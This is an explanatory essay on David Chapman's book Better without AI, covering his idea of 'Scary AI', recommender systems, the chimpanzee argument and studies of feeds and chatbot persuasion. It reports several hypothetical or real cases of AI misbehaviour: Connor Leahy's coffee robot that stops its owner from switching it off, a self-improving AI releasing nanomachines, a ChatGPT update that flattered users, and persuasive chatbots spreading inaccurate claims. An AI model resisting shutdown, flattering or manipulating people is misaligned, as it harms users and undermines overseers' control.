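# David Chapman on "Scary AI": how AI could cause a catastrophe without superintelligence

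## Who David Chapman is and what he means by Scary AI

David Chapman is a writer and former artificial intelligence researcher. In his free online book *Better without AI*, he argues that current and near-future AI could cause disasters as bad as the worst wars and oppressions in history. He calls AI that could do this Scary AI, a label that covers systems with nothing like a mind as well as the thinking machines of science fiction. He holds that AI becomes dangerous when it creates large new pools of unchecked power, and that the risk is the same whether people or AI systems exploit them. His account does not require a machine that outthinks humanity, which is where better-known accounts of AI catastrophe begin.

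### From Sonja to *Better without AI*

Chapman earned an undergraduate degree in mathematics and a doctorate in AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He later founded, ran and sold a biotech informatics company, according to his main website, *Meaningness*. His doctoral thesis, *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (1990), which he also published as a book with light revisions, describes Sonja, a program that used vision to guide its actions. Sonja could run on its own, but it could also take instructions from a person, which it interpreted using what it was seeing and doing. It relied on visual search and on visual routines, short sequences of simple visual operations that earlier researchers had proposed from experiments on human sight. Chapman limited its computations to those that brain-like hardware could plausibly carry out.

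Chapman also wrote a paper called "What Are Plans For?" with a fellow student, Philip Agre. Both men worked under the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and the three were early researchers in what became known as nouvelle AI. They expected intelligent behaviour to emerge from a system's interactions with its surroundings, and did not try to specify all of it in advance. The paper became a founding text of "reactive planning", in which a system chooses each action as circumstances change, though neither man approved of the term. This history may help explain the later book, because Chapman spent his doctorate on systems that act without a complete plan and so had little reason to suppose that a dangerous system must scheme as a person does.

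Since then, Chapman has mostly written web books, which run over dozens of linked pages. *Meaningness*, which he began about 25 years ago, is about problems of meaning and meaninglessness, and *In the Cells of the Eggplant* is about how to use systematic reasoning while paying attention to context and purpose. He also writes about Buddhism. His interest in meaning carries over into his work on AI. In "Only you can stop an AI apocalypse", the opening chapter of *Better without AI*, he predicts that people will feel their loss of understanding as "pervasive helplessness and meaninglessness".

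Chapman's *Better without AI* dates from 2023. Its blurb describes ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, as a sudden arrival. The security expert Bruce Schneier recommended Chapman's writing on the subject in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* on 1 June 2023, and the bookseller Booktopia dates the paperback to 29 December of that year. The opening chapter is followed by a section called "What is the Scary kind of AI?" and then a section of scenarios. Chapman also sets out seven kinds of action that readers can take. The book's website also has separate essays, a running commentary on AI news, and a companion text, *Gradient Dissent*, in which he examines the technical defects of current AI. The companion's title is a pun on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training.

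### Power as the mark of Scary AI

A pool of power, in Chapman's sense, is a concentration of power that AI creates and that people or AI systems could exploit. Software that picks what a billion people read each morning would be an example. Whoever can steer it has a power that no newspaper editor ever had. The readers would be in much the same position whether a government or a company's advertising department steered the software, or the software optimized for a target that its makers had set carelessly.

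A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers, defines it as "a mind that is much more intelligent than any human", but Chapman separates being superintelligent from being mind-like. Mind-like AI is imagined as having a self, intentions and plans, as a person does. An agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal without being told each step. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its designers or users intend.

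These ideas usually appear together. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have reason to seek power over them if the agents' objectives were problematic, since power is useful for so many ends. In Chapman's argument, people may already have created the power by building AI and putting it to work, and the danger exists before any machine has goals of its own.

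The technology that best fits his description is the recommender, ordinary software that chooses which posts, videos, products or advertisements each user sees. Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, writes that recommenders do more than reflect users' preferences and increasingly shape social interactions as well as digital environments. If Chapman is right, a recommender's lack of a self does not make it safe.

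His test therefore sorts AI systems by their effects, and inspecting a system's code will not settle whether it passes. The same recommender could be harmless in a small bookshop and scary if it controlled a country's news. This approach makes the category very wide. In *Moderate apocalypses* (2025), a thread posted by the member chavenet on the discussion site MetaFilter, one reader objected that Chapman counts corporate behaviour, web advertising and assorted social ills as "AI". The objection matters to anyone who wants to know how much of the harm comes from the software and how much from the company that runs it. Chapman needs that distinction less, because he rates the risk the same whoever does the exploiting, but a regulator deciding whether to restrict the software or the company would still need it.

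### Between AI ethics and AI safety

Chapman places his subject between AI ethics and AI safety, both of which he defines narrowly. He uses "AI ethics" to mean concern about states and powerful corporations using present AI to categorise individuals unfairly, particularly where this repeats old patterns of discrimination. He uses "AI safety" to mean concern about extreme scenarios in which hypothetical future technology causes human extinction. He thinks it is easy but mistaken to dismiss the first set of concerns as insignificant and the second as improbable. He is interested in a "broad middle ground" of dangers that are more consequential than those of AI ethics and more likely than those of AI safety.

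Chapman calls the disasters in this middle ground "moderate apocalypses". They stop short of extinction, but they could be worse than what he calls run-of-the-mill disasters "that kill only a few million people". The worst would be comparable to history's worst wars, which killed tens of millions. He counts oppression as well as death. Chapman fears that AI systems nobody understands will destroy people's ability to make sense of the world, and therefore their ability to act in it. He says these systems already make major social and cultural decisions. People may then become helpless, or they may revolt against the machines and, in doing so, wreck systems they depend on for survival.

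These dangers are almost by definition bigger than the ones Chapman assigns to AI ethics, but the claim that they are more likely than extinction needs evidence. History provides some, since wars and tyrannies on this scale happened more than once in the twentieth century, while human extinction has no precedent. Chapman's scenarios also require less, because he considers current AI potentially apocalyptic "even without further technological development". Neither point shows that AI would cause the next such disaster. One of the MetaFilter critics complained that Chapman refuses to think through how likely his scenarios are, and a ranking of risks by likelihood is hard to defend without that analysis.

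The middle ground was also not quite as empty in 2023 as Chapman suggests when he says that earlier discussions had mainly neglected it. Schneier quotes Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who argued at about the same time that existing AI and its plausible extensions would worsen inequality and, in the hands of "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations", undermine individual and collective freedom. This worry about power goes well beyond unfair categorisation. Chapman extends such worries to catastrophes on the scale of a world war.

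### The case for shutting AI down

Chapman concludes in his opening chapter that "we should shut AI down" unless someone can find a specific path to a good outcome and have some confidence in taking it. He argues that nobody knows how present AI systems work, what they can do or what their broader effects will be, yet they seem startlingly powerful, and he finds that combination dangerous.

Chapman expects governments to take radical actions that make no sense to their own leaders, and corporations to find their own strategies incomprehensible. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum known for long-running arguments about AI and extinction, replied that the general population already doesn't understand many of the decisions that governments and organisations make. That is true, but a citizen baffled by a tax rule today can in principle find an official who knows the reason for it. If the rule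 came from a system that nobody understands, there may be no such official.

Chapman says that, without technical understanding, people who worry about AI have fallen back on scenarios, or stories about what it may do. By his count, they have produced a few dozen reasonably detailed and plausible scenarios that end badly, and none that end well. Another LessWrong commenter flatly disagreed, saying that good scenarios do exist and that research into the inner workings of AI systems gave grounds for hope. By Chapman's own description, the scenarios also come from people concerned about risk, who write about what concerns them, so they are a poor sample of possible futures.

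The count works better as a challenge to AI's promoters. Chapman writes that promises of an AI utopia "lack any specific substance". If the people building a powerful technology cannot describe how it will turn out well, that weakens the case for the project, no matter who wrote the bad stories.

To change his mind, Chapman asks for a specific path to a good future and grounds for trusting it. A list of benefits would not be enough, because he thinks people can probably have AI's hypothetical benefits without running its risks. A defender of AI would have to show that the benefits depend on it and that the route to them avoids the disasters. Much of the disagreement between Chapman and his critics is about who bears this burden of proof. The LessWrong commenter who rejected his count also observed that predictions of catastrophe have a poor record and that most technologies turn out to matter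 less than people expect, which would put the burden back on Chapman. The first observation is a stronger argument against forecasts of extinction than against forecasts of disasters that have happened before. The second is harder to answer in general terms, so much depends on the details of his scenarios.

### Responses to the book

Schneier's recommendation is one line in a list of further reading: "David Chapman is good on scary AI." He wrote it while explaining that he did not expect AI to cause extinction, although he had just signed a public statement that put that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. He thought the risk was comparable to the other two and worth taking seriously, but no cause for panic. About a month earlier, he had told a security conference that humanity's power was becoming too great for its systems of governance, a view similar to Chapman's.

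LessWrong readers responded more warmly than one might expect, since the forum's central fear is human extinction, which Chapman takes seriously but considers less likely than the disasters he writes about. One reader found the section on Scary AI a useful alternative to the usual picture of the risk and said the book had moved him fairly strongly, but not completely, towards its conclusions. Another shared Chapman's scepticism about scenarios that require an AI to improve itself at enormous speed and then build deadly nanomachines. This reader also liked Chapman's idea of treating AI-generated content as a consumer hazard, but thought Chapman was too quick to dismiss theoretical work on alignment. A third was not sure that middling disasters are more likely than very good or very bad outcomes.

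The MetaFilter thread, from 23 January 2025, was more hostile. One member welcomed "thoughtful measured takes". Another doubted that AI was powerful, though progress over the next two years has made that doubt outdated. A third thought the book was by someone from an earlier AI boom who resented the success of neural networks, which is a claim about Chapman's motive and doesn't address his argument. The most substantial critic said that the idea that recommenders could bring on an apocalypse rests on "an overly-online view of human behavior", and that Chapman badly underestimates how adaptable people are. The first objection is the stronger one, because Chapman's case depends on how much software that selects content can influence people who also have jobs, families and neighbours. The second is weaker because people can adapt after a catastrophe and still have suffered it, as Europeans did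 after a war that had killed tens of millions of people by 1945.

In March 2026, Chapman still described AI on his site as "harmful and risky" and sent readers to *Better without AI* to learn how to stop it. In that spring's episodes of his *Meaningness Podcast*, he talked mostly about meaning and Buddhism. In one, he said the *Meaningness* book no longer reflects his understanding, although he does not think anything in it is wrong.

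## Why Chapman looks at power and not at intelligence

In the chapter "Fear AI power", Chapman argues that superintelligence should scare people only insofar as it gives a machine superpowers. A machine that could empty bank accounts or start a war would worry him even if it were unintelligent. He suggests that the best protection may be to work out which powers AI could plausibly gain and guard against the specific harms of each.

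Chapman's position combines three claims that are easy to confuse: that an AI can be dangerous without resembling a mind, that nobody understands intelligence well enough to treat it as a single quantity that engineers can increase, and that more intelligence does not by itself bring more power. A reader could accept that a mindless system can do great harm and still expect a more intelligent system to be more powerful. Chapman is also more certain of some claims than others. He states without qualification that mindless systems can be dangerous. He mostly says that neither he nor anyone else understands intelligence well. He supports the claim about power with a historical argument, and his confidence in it varies from step to step.

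### Danger without a mind

Matt Arnold reads *Better without AI* aloud, with Chapman's permission, in the podcast Fluidity (2024), and the episode notes summarise each chapter. Chapman thinks the common intuition that intelligence requires some special mental feature, such as self-awareness, causes confusion, because nobody can say coherently what the feature is or what part it plays in intelligent action. He suggests that it "may be best" to treat mental characteristics as lying in the eye of the beholder, which would make them "mainly irrelevant" to the risks of AI.

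He treats agency the same way. Most stories of AI catastrophe involve a machine that pursues goals that conflict with human ones, and many people dismiss them because they think machines can't have real goals. Chapman replies that agency is a nebulous idea, and that the risk seems to remain even without "real" agency. The notes to that chapter in Fluidity link to a video in which white blood cells look as if they have agency. A white blood cell follows chemical traces to a bacterium and eats it without knowing what a bacterium is.

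Some of the people who most fear superintelligence agree with him on this. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in June 2023, Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, described a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible. It smashes through a wall on the way, and when its owner reaches for the off button, it stops the owner. Leahy said the robot needs neither consciousness nor a will to live to do this. It compares the outcomes of being switched off and staying on, and predicts that it won't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

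Rao goes further than Chapman in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. He calls the mental traits people cite when discussing dangerous AI "philosophical nonsense", though he grants that the words may point to something real, much as "dark matter" does in physics. The writer Sarah Constantin takes the opposing view in *Rethinking AI*. She thinks that goal-seeking is special, that humans and other mammals clearly have it, and that it may include awareness of one's own existence. She thinks an AI without it could not robustly protect itself or gather resources. If she is right, one large class of disasters does depend on a mental feature, even if others do not.

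In Fluidity's *Diverse Forms Of Agency* (2023), Chapman calls it "a mistake" to think that only human-like agency is dangerous, because people who think so may miss AIs that cause "agent-like harms in inhuman ways". This is a good point, since a system can have some of the properties that make up agency without having the others. A program may adjust its actions to reach a target without any memory of the previous day. Many programs responding to one another may push events in a steady direction even if none of them has a plan, as traders do in a market panic.

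Chapman also thinks that speculation about autonomous AI assumes simplistic theories of motivation and confuses them with theories of ethics. He thinks that building systems on these ideas would produce "monsters."

Agency still matters. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, argues that agency gives AI systems abilities that passive ones lack, along with distinctive risks. A burst dam can flood a town, but the water doesn't look for another way through once engineers have repaired the wall. A system that tries again by a different route is harder to contain, whether or not we call its goals real. Chapman shows that something can be dangerous without having a mind, but he neither shows nor claims that a passive system is as dangerous as a persistent one.

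### Intelligence as one quantity or many

Chapman (2023) objects to all three words in "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for AI that can do most of what people can, because he thinks each one misleads people trying to understand risk. He objects to the word "intelligence" without denying that intelligence exists. Arnold and Chapman (2024) say in *The Role Of Intelligence In Science* that precise definitions are unnecessary, but that discussions of world-transforming AI seem to depend on unstated models of intelligence and of science. If those models are wrong, forecasts based on them may be wrong too.

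Others have made the complaint more bluntly. In an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected to merging many separate mechanisms into "a global variable called 'intelligence'" and then extrapolating it with "a comic-book prefix" ("super"). He would rather people studied what particular algorithms can and cannot do. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the picture of AI moving up a single scale past the mouse, the village idiot and Einstein. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, in combinations not found in any person.

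Part of this dispute can be tested with data. Researchers give many AI models the same set of tests and check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the rest. They then use factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists developed for human test scores, to look for a small number of hidden dimensions that would explain the pattern. If one dimension explains nearly all of the variation, the models differ mainly in how capable they are overall, but if several are needed, a single score misses real differences between them.

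Early results were mixed. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and concluded that their performance did not reflect a single ability. Three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explained most of the variance, and each related differently to model size. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found that one factor explained 85% of the variance in performance. Ilić used far more models, 1,232 from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, but the larger leaderboard had only a handful of tests and listed many close variants of the same few systems, which makes a single factor easier to find.

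Later work has mostly favoured one large dimension, with some variation left unexplained. The research group Epoch AI now combines scores from many benchmarks into a capabilities index. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch researcher Greg Burnham found a dominant general dimension and a smaller one that set Anthropic's Claude models apart. Those models were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

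This counts against the strongest version of the claim that intelligence is many unrelated things. Engineers who spend more on training can expect most scores to rise, which is roughly what people mean by scaling intelligence up. But a shared factor may only reflect a shared cause. In a school with pupils aged five to eighteen, height, vocabulary and arithmetic would all rise together because they increase with age, even though they are not one ability. AI models differ greatly in their size and amount of training, which could explain their shared factor in the same way. The tests also measure only answers to questions and success at set tasks, not what a model could bring about in the world, so even a perfect single scale of intelligence would not affect Chapman's argument about power.

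### The chimpanzee argument

The usual argument that greater intelligence will bring greater power compares humans with chimpanzees. Humans are somewhat like chimpanzees but cleverer, and they decide what happens to chimpanzees. The argument goes that a machine cleverer than humans would therefore decide what happens to humans. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* traces one use of the analogy to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that AI will probably cause human extinction. He put it to the AI researcher François Chollet in 2017.

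Chapman complains that writers on AI risk take the step from superintelligence to superpowers for granted and never examine it in detail. His reply to the chimpanzee comparison is historical:

1. For hundreds of thousands of years, humans had the brains of their species and were no more powerful than chimpanzees.
2. Technologies that gave people much more power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. The cause was "apparently" cultural evolution and not any increase in innate intelligence.
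3. The far larger increase in power that began with the industrial revolution was "almost certainly" not due to innate intelligence either.

If he is right, the comparison is wrong to focus on intelligence. People rule over chimpanzees because of what people have accumulated, and for most of human beings' existence they had accumulated very little.

The first step is overstated. Long before farming began about 12,000 years ago, people used fire, hunted large animals with spears and lived in climates that would kill a chimpanzee. By around 50,000 years ago they had crossed the sea to Australia. But a weaker version still holds, because the hunters of that time had no cities, writing or engines, and nothing suggests that their descendants needed better brains to invent them.

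The step about culture has good support. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that the crucial human advantage is the ability to learn from others, which lets useful techniques build up over many lifetimes. A person can prepare a poisonous root safely by following a recipe that nobody alive fully understands. Henrich also reports that chimpanzees do better than people on some tests of working memory and quick reaction.

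The claim about the industrial revolution is the safest of the three. The revolution took only a few generations, too few for human brains to have evolved much. Eighteenth-century engineers could develop steam power because they had mines that needed pumping, metalworkers who could bore an accurate cylinder, and investors who could expect to keep their profits. An equally gifted engineer in ancient Rome did not have all three.

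However, Chapman's historical evidence has an unavoidable limitation. Innate intelligence stayed about the same throughout the periods he describes, so it cannot explain why power rose when it did. For the same reason, the history cannot show what would happen if intelligence rose too. Similarly, oxygen that was in a room all week doesn't explain why a fire started on Tuesday, but adding more would still make the fire burn harder.

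Chimpanzees are a reason to think that intelligence matters after all. Their line and ours separated about six million years ago. They have some culture, including tools that the young learn to use from their elders, but they have never built on it as people have. Human brains have about three times the mass of theirs, and humans also evolved language and deliberate teaching. Culture may begin to accumulate only above some threshold of intelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that humans may be about the least intelligent animals able to build a civilisation, having started one as soon as they could. If so, we can learn from human history about life just above the threshold, but very little about life far beyond it.

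A threshold of intelligence for gaining power would not mean that intelligence is enough. Killer whales have large brains and pass on hunting techniques, but they cannot light a fire. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that comparing humans with chimpanzees gives a sample of one, and asks about other pairs of species. Rats are less intelligent than chimpanzees, but they live on almost every continent, while chimpanzees are endangered. An animal's power also depends on its hands, numbers and habits. For an AI, the equivalents would be the machines it can operate, the number of copies running and the permissions people have given it.

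The strongest answer to Chapman accepts his view that power comes from accumulated knowledge. A person needs about twenty years to absorb a small part of what earlier generations found out, and that knowledge is lost when the person dies. A company can train one AI on a large share of everything people have written, run thousands of copies at once and pass on an improvement to all of them in an afternoon. If culture made humans powerful, a system that copies and accumulates knowledge faster than people can is a strong candidate to produce the next large increase in power, even if it is no cleverer than they are.

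That conclusion fits Chapman's view that AI can be dangerous without superintelligence. But it also makes his history much less reassuring to people worried about superintelligence, because a very intelligent machine would have the advantages of copying too. His argument still has support from the parts of culture that nobody has written down, such as a glassblower's manual skill, the trust between a bank and its customers, and the factories themselves.

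### Self-improvement and nanomachines

Chapman discusses the extreme case in his chapter on superintelligence, which begins with the possibility that AI will kill the reader before they finish reading it. The LessWrong reviewer who shared his scepticism described his scenario, in which an AI rewrites itself at tremendous speed, works out physics in seconds and releases nanomachines, microscopic robots that kill everyone. Chapman grants that nobody could prevent this, but he doubts it would happen because it requires several enormous leaps.

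The reviewer knew the standard defence, which is that nanomachines are only an example and a more plausible technology could take their place, but he wasn't sure that one could. The best substitute he had heard of was a deadly engineered virus. He doubted that even this would kill everyone, although the mass suffering it caused would be "grounds enough for extreme concern". In Chapman's terms, that would be a moderate apocalypse. Chapman's question about powers is useful here because once someone has to name the weapon, others can ask who could make it, how many people it could kill and how to stop it.

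The idea of self-improvement has held up better than that of nanomachines. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began with the great deal of labour that people already put into improving AI by designing new chips, writing new software and running larger training runs. An AI that could do that labour would speed up the making of its successors. It wouldn't need to solve physics in seconds, and AI systems now do part of the work. But the speed of this loop is limited, because someone still has to build the chip factories and each large training run takes time.

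### Whether AI would speed up science

To gain power by inventing things, AI would have to be good at science. Chapman says the part intelligence plays in science and technology is "mainly unknown", and that nobody has a good explanation of how AI would radically accelerate them. He proposes looking at what the best scientists do. In his fourth chapter, he suggests that AI may be unnecessary for rapid progress, "or even irrelevant". Progress requires experiments, and he says proposals for automating them with AI "appear mistaken". He expects more from removing obstacles to research and from the rare social groups in which breakthroughs tend to cluster. Where AI would help, he prefers systems that specialise in particular technical tasks. He thinks such systems are probably feasible, useful and safe.

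Constantin shares the doubt about experiments. She does not believe that papers, manuals and diagrams contain enough information for an AI to invent things that work on the first try. The argument is plausible where an invention could behave unexpectedly in the real world, but it is weaker in mathematics, where proofs don't depend on experiments.

In autumn 2026 AI systems produced several such proofs. On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A computer-checkable version followed the next day, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). VP ≠ VNP means that some quantities can't be computed with any reasonable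 number of additions and multiplications, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the late 1970s. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the most important result of the year in his field, "for now".

These results show that AI can contribute to progress in at least some fields. They also fit Chapman's view of culture better than one might expect. In October OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a central theory of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), a committee of five outside experts, accepted the proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. The AI had added to knowledge that people had spent decades building. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer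 can check a finished proof step by step. No program can check a new drug that way, and a theorem about waves can't be used as a weapon.

Hong and colleagues (2026) got a very different result for laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, either with help from mid-2025 AI models or with the internet alone. About 5% of the participants with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, which was not a significant difference.

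The trial had so few successes in either group that it could have missed a moderate benefit. Its results suggest that good advice did not quickly turn beginners into competent experimenters, as Chapman and Constantin would expect of knowledge that is partly manual skill. The results are weaker evidence about trained biologists, who might get more from the same advice, and about the much stronger models of late 2026. The trial also didn't test the automated experiments that Chapman doubts, since people did all the handling. Testing those would require a trial in which robots do the lab work. Constantin once thought AI-trained industrial robots weren't going to happen, but she has changed her mind.

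## How AI that is nothing like a mind could bring down institutions

Chapman advises asking which powers an AI could gain, and his main example is the power that recommender systems already have over what billions of people read and watch. In *Apocalypse now*, Chapman (2023) sketches several disasters that could grow out of current AI and explores one route by which it might cause human extinction in the near term, though he thinks lesser disasters are more likely. The notes in Fluidity attribute the danger to AI's "proven ability to shatter societies and cultures".

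### Mooglebook

"Mooglebook" is Chapman's name for the giant technology companies, treated as one. The name combines Google and Facebook, and the M could stand for Microsoft or Meta. In Brigitte Gemme's summary, from her July 2024 review of Chapman's book, Mooglebook's recommender systems already manipulate people's thoughts and disable institutions to benefit shareholders.

The first chapter of scenarios, "At war with the machines", has the summary "The AI apocalypse is now." The enemy in this war has no aims beyond a number that its makers told it to raise. Put in order, the scenario runs like this:

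1. A company trains a recommender to hold people's attention, which it sells to advertisers.
2. The recommender shows people more of whatever provokes them, because that holds their attention.
3. People and organisations that want an audience produce more of the same, and so in effect work for the software.
4. The advertising revenue pays for more AI.
5. Governments, universities and the press come to rely on systems they don't understand, and lose the ability to explain their own decisions.
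6. People become helpless, or they revolt and destroy systems they depend on.

Nobody in this scenario has to plan a disaster. An editor runs the kind of headline that did well last week, and an engineer releases the software version that kept users online longer. The steps can also happen separately, so a government department that relied on a chatbot could lose track of its own decisions even if recommenders turned out to be harmless.

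### What recommenders select

A typical recommender estimates how likely a user is to click on each post, comment on it, share it or keep watching. It combines these estimates into a score, using weights the company chose, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. The formula can favour posts that provoke anger even if it has no separate term for anger. From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, according to internal documents that The Washington Post reported on in 2021.

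In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 about posts the algorithm had picked for them and posts they would have seen in date order. Of the political posts the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in date order, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. The users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts. This is good evidence that a recommender can favor provocative posts, though angry political posts were also common in date order.

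The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that software rewarded for clicks does best by changing its users until they are easier to predict, and that people with extreme views may be easier to predict. The software could do this without understanding what an opinion is. Nobody has yet shown a commercial recommender doing it. The audiobook notes to Chapman's chapter recommend an interview with Russell as an introduction to "recommender alignment", the study of how to make recommenders serve their users.

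### Whether feeds change people's minds

The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US election, when Meta worked with outside academics to change the feeds of consenting users. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, and gave some of them a feed in date order for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, so the usual algorithm was good at holding attention. But their political attitudes and their dislike of the other party did not change significantly.

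In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) showed some users about a third less content from like-minded sources and found no measurable effect on attitudes either. On YouTube, researchers altered more than 125,000 recommendations, which changed the videos people watched but hardly changed their views on policy in the short term.

These results count heavily against the idea that a feed quickly turns moderate people into extremists. They are weaker evidence about whole societies, because each experiment changed only a few people's feeds, and those people could still be affected by what everyone else's feeds were doing to the society around them. Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had brought in emergency measures against misinformation during the election, so the algorithm in the experiment may have shown people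 less misinformation than usual.

More recent experiments on X have found effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to a feed ordered by the algorithm or by date for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from date order to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Switching from the algorithm to date order had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they stopped using it. That may be why turning off Facebook's algorithm in 2020 did so little. Neither switch on X affected how much people disliked the other party.

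Piccardi and colleagues did find such an effect, reported in *Science* in November 2025. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down their feeds. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compared this to three years of change in such feelings in the United States. A two-point change would probably be too small to notice in one person, and a ten-day experiment can't show whether the effect would last or grow.

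In 2025, Larooij and Törnberg simulated a social network to test whether such networks develop problems without a recommender. Language models played the users, who could post, repost and follow one another. Echo chambers formed even without an algorithm designed to maximise engagement, and a feed in date order gave extreme users more of an advantage. The best remedy they tried, promoting posts that appealed to both sides, helped only a little. However, language models are trained on a great deal of text about angry people on social media, so the simulation may have reproduced patterns from that text.

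A critic in chavenet's thread thought Chapman overrated the influence of online life, and the small effects in these experiments mostly support the critic. But small effects can matter in a close election, and an experiment on individual users cannot detect how a recommender affects the politicians and journalists those users read.

### Working for the software

In 2018, Facebook changed its feed to favour posts that attracted comments and reshares. A year later, two of its researchers recorded in an internal report what political parties in Europe had told them. The Wall Street Journal published parts of the report in 2021. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the algorithm change. Chapman's scenario depends on organisations changing their behaviour to suit software, as this party did.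 But the figure is the party's estimate of its own posts, and nobody knows how many other parties did the same.

Chapman goes further and claims, in Fluidity's summary, that recommenders unintentionally create new viral ideologies, which could cause societies to collapse. The critic in chavenet's thread was particularly scornful of this part of the book, saying it relied on a deterministic view of human behaviour that history doesn't support.

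QAnon, the belief that a secret ring of child abusers controlled American politics, began in 2017 on 4chan, an anonymous message board without a recommender. Facebook's recommender then helped it spread. In 2019, a Facebook researcher set up an account for a fictional conservative mother in North Carolina, and within two days Facebook suggested QAnon groups to that account. People invented QAnon, though, and it is still conjecture that a recommender could create an ideology by itself.

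Another participant in the thread asked whether capitalism was really to blame, since the process depends on data collected for advertising. Facebook's emoji weights suggest that this is at least partly right. In September 2020 its staff cut the weight of the angry face to zero. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were just as active. The harm had come from a setting that employees could change, and some of them had raised concerns years earlier. A small newspaper that depends on Facebook for readers can't change the settings, so it has the same problem whether the software or the company's management is at fault.

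The claim about money is out of date. According to Fluidity, Chapman says that most funding for AI research comes from the advertising industry, perhaps because the companies want a good image to offset the obvious harms they cause. In 2023, Google's parent company earned about three-quarters of its revenue from advertising, and Meta earned nearly all of its revenue that way. Since then, AI companies have gained many customers who pay for AI itself, so AI would keep growing even if every recommender stopped making money. This makes the loop in the scenario less important, but it doesn't make AI any easier to stop.

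Chapman (2023), in *Who is in control of AI?*, suggests that it may already be too late to shut down the systems that could destroy civilisation. India's experience with TikTok gives him some support. The government banned the app in June 2020, when it had about 200 million Indian users, and many of them moved to similar short-video feeds on Instagram and YouTube. The ban showed that a state can remove a giant recommender almost overnight with little disruption, but it did not rid India of recommenders.

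### From provocation to world war

In the book's world-war scenario, according to one reviewer, text generators optimised for engagement provoke people into political activism, which leads to a world war. A generator could write something new for each reader, measure the response and try again, whereas a recommender can only choose from what people have already posted.

Chapman mentions a short story on this theme, Scott Alexander's "Sort By Controversial". Programmers train a text generator on arguments from Reddit, and it learns to produce statements so divisive that colleagues who read one turn on each other. Half of them think the statement is obviously true, and the other half can't believe any decent person would agree with it.

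Companies have already taken a few steps in this direction, mostly without provoking anyone. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users excessively. The company thought training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. That September, Meta and OpenAI both launched feeds of AI-generated video. A generator designed to please users may become flattering before it becomes divisive, although telling people that all their grievances are justified can be both.

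The best evidence on persuasion comes from Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots based on 19 language models. The researchers estimated that a conversation with a chatbot that combined the most persuasive methods would move people about 16 points towards its position on a 100-point scale, and 26 points if they disagreed at the start. In follow-ups a month later, more than a third of the effect remained.

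Packing the conversation with factual claims increased persuasion much more than tailoring arguments to the individual, which made little difference. The most persuasive chatbots were also less accurate, and with the strongest combination, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. That fits Chapman's fear of persuasive nonsense. But the researchers paid people to take part and told the chatbots which side to argue. Outside an experiment, a chatbot can only persuade people who want to talk to it about politics, and changing someone's mind about taxes is a much smaller effect than getting them to join a riot.

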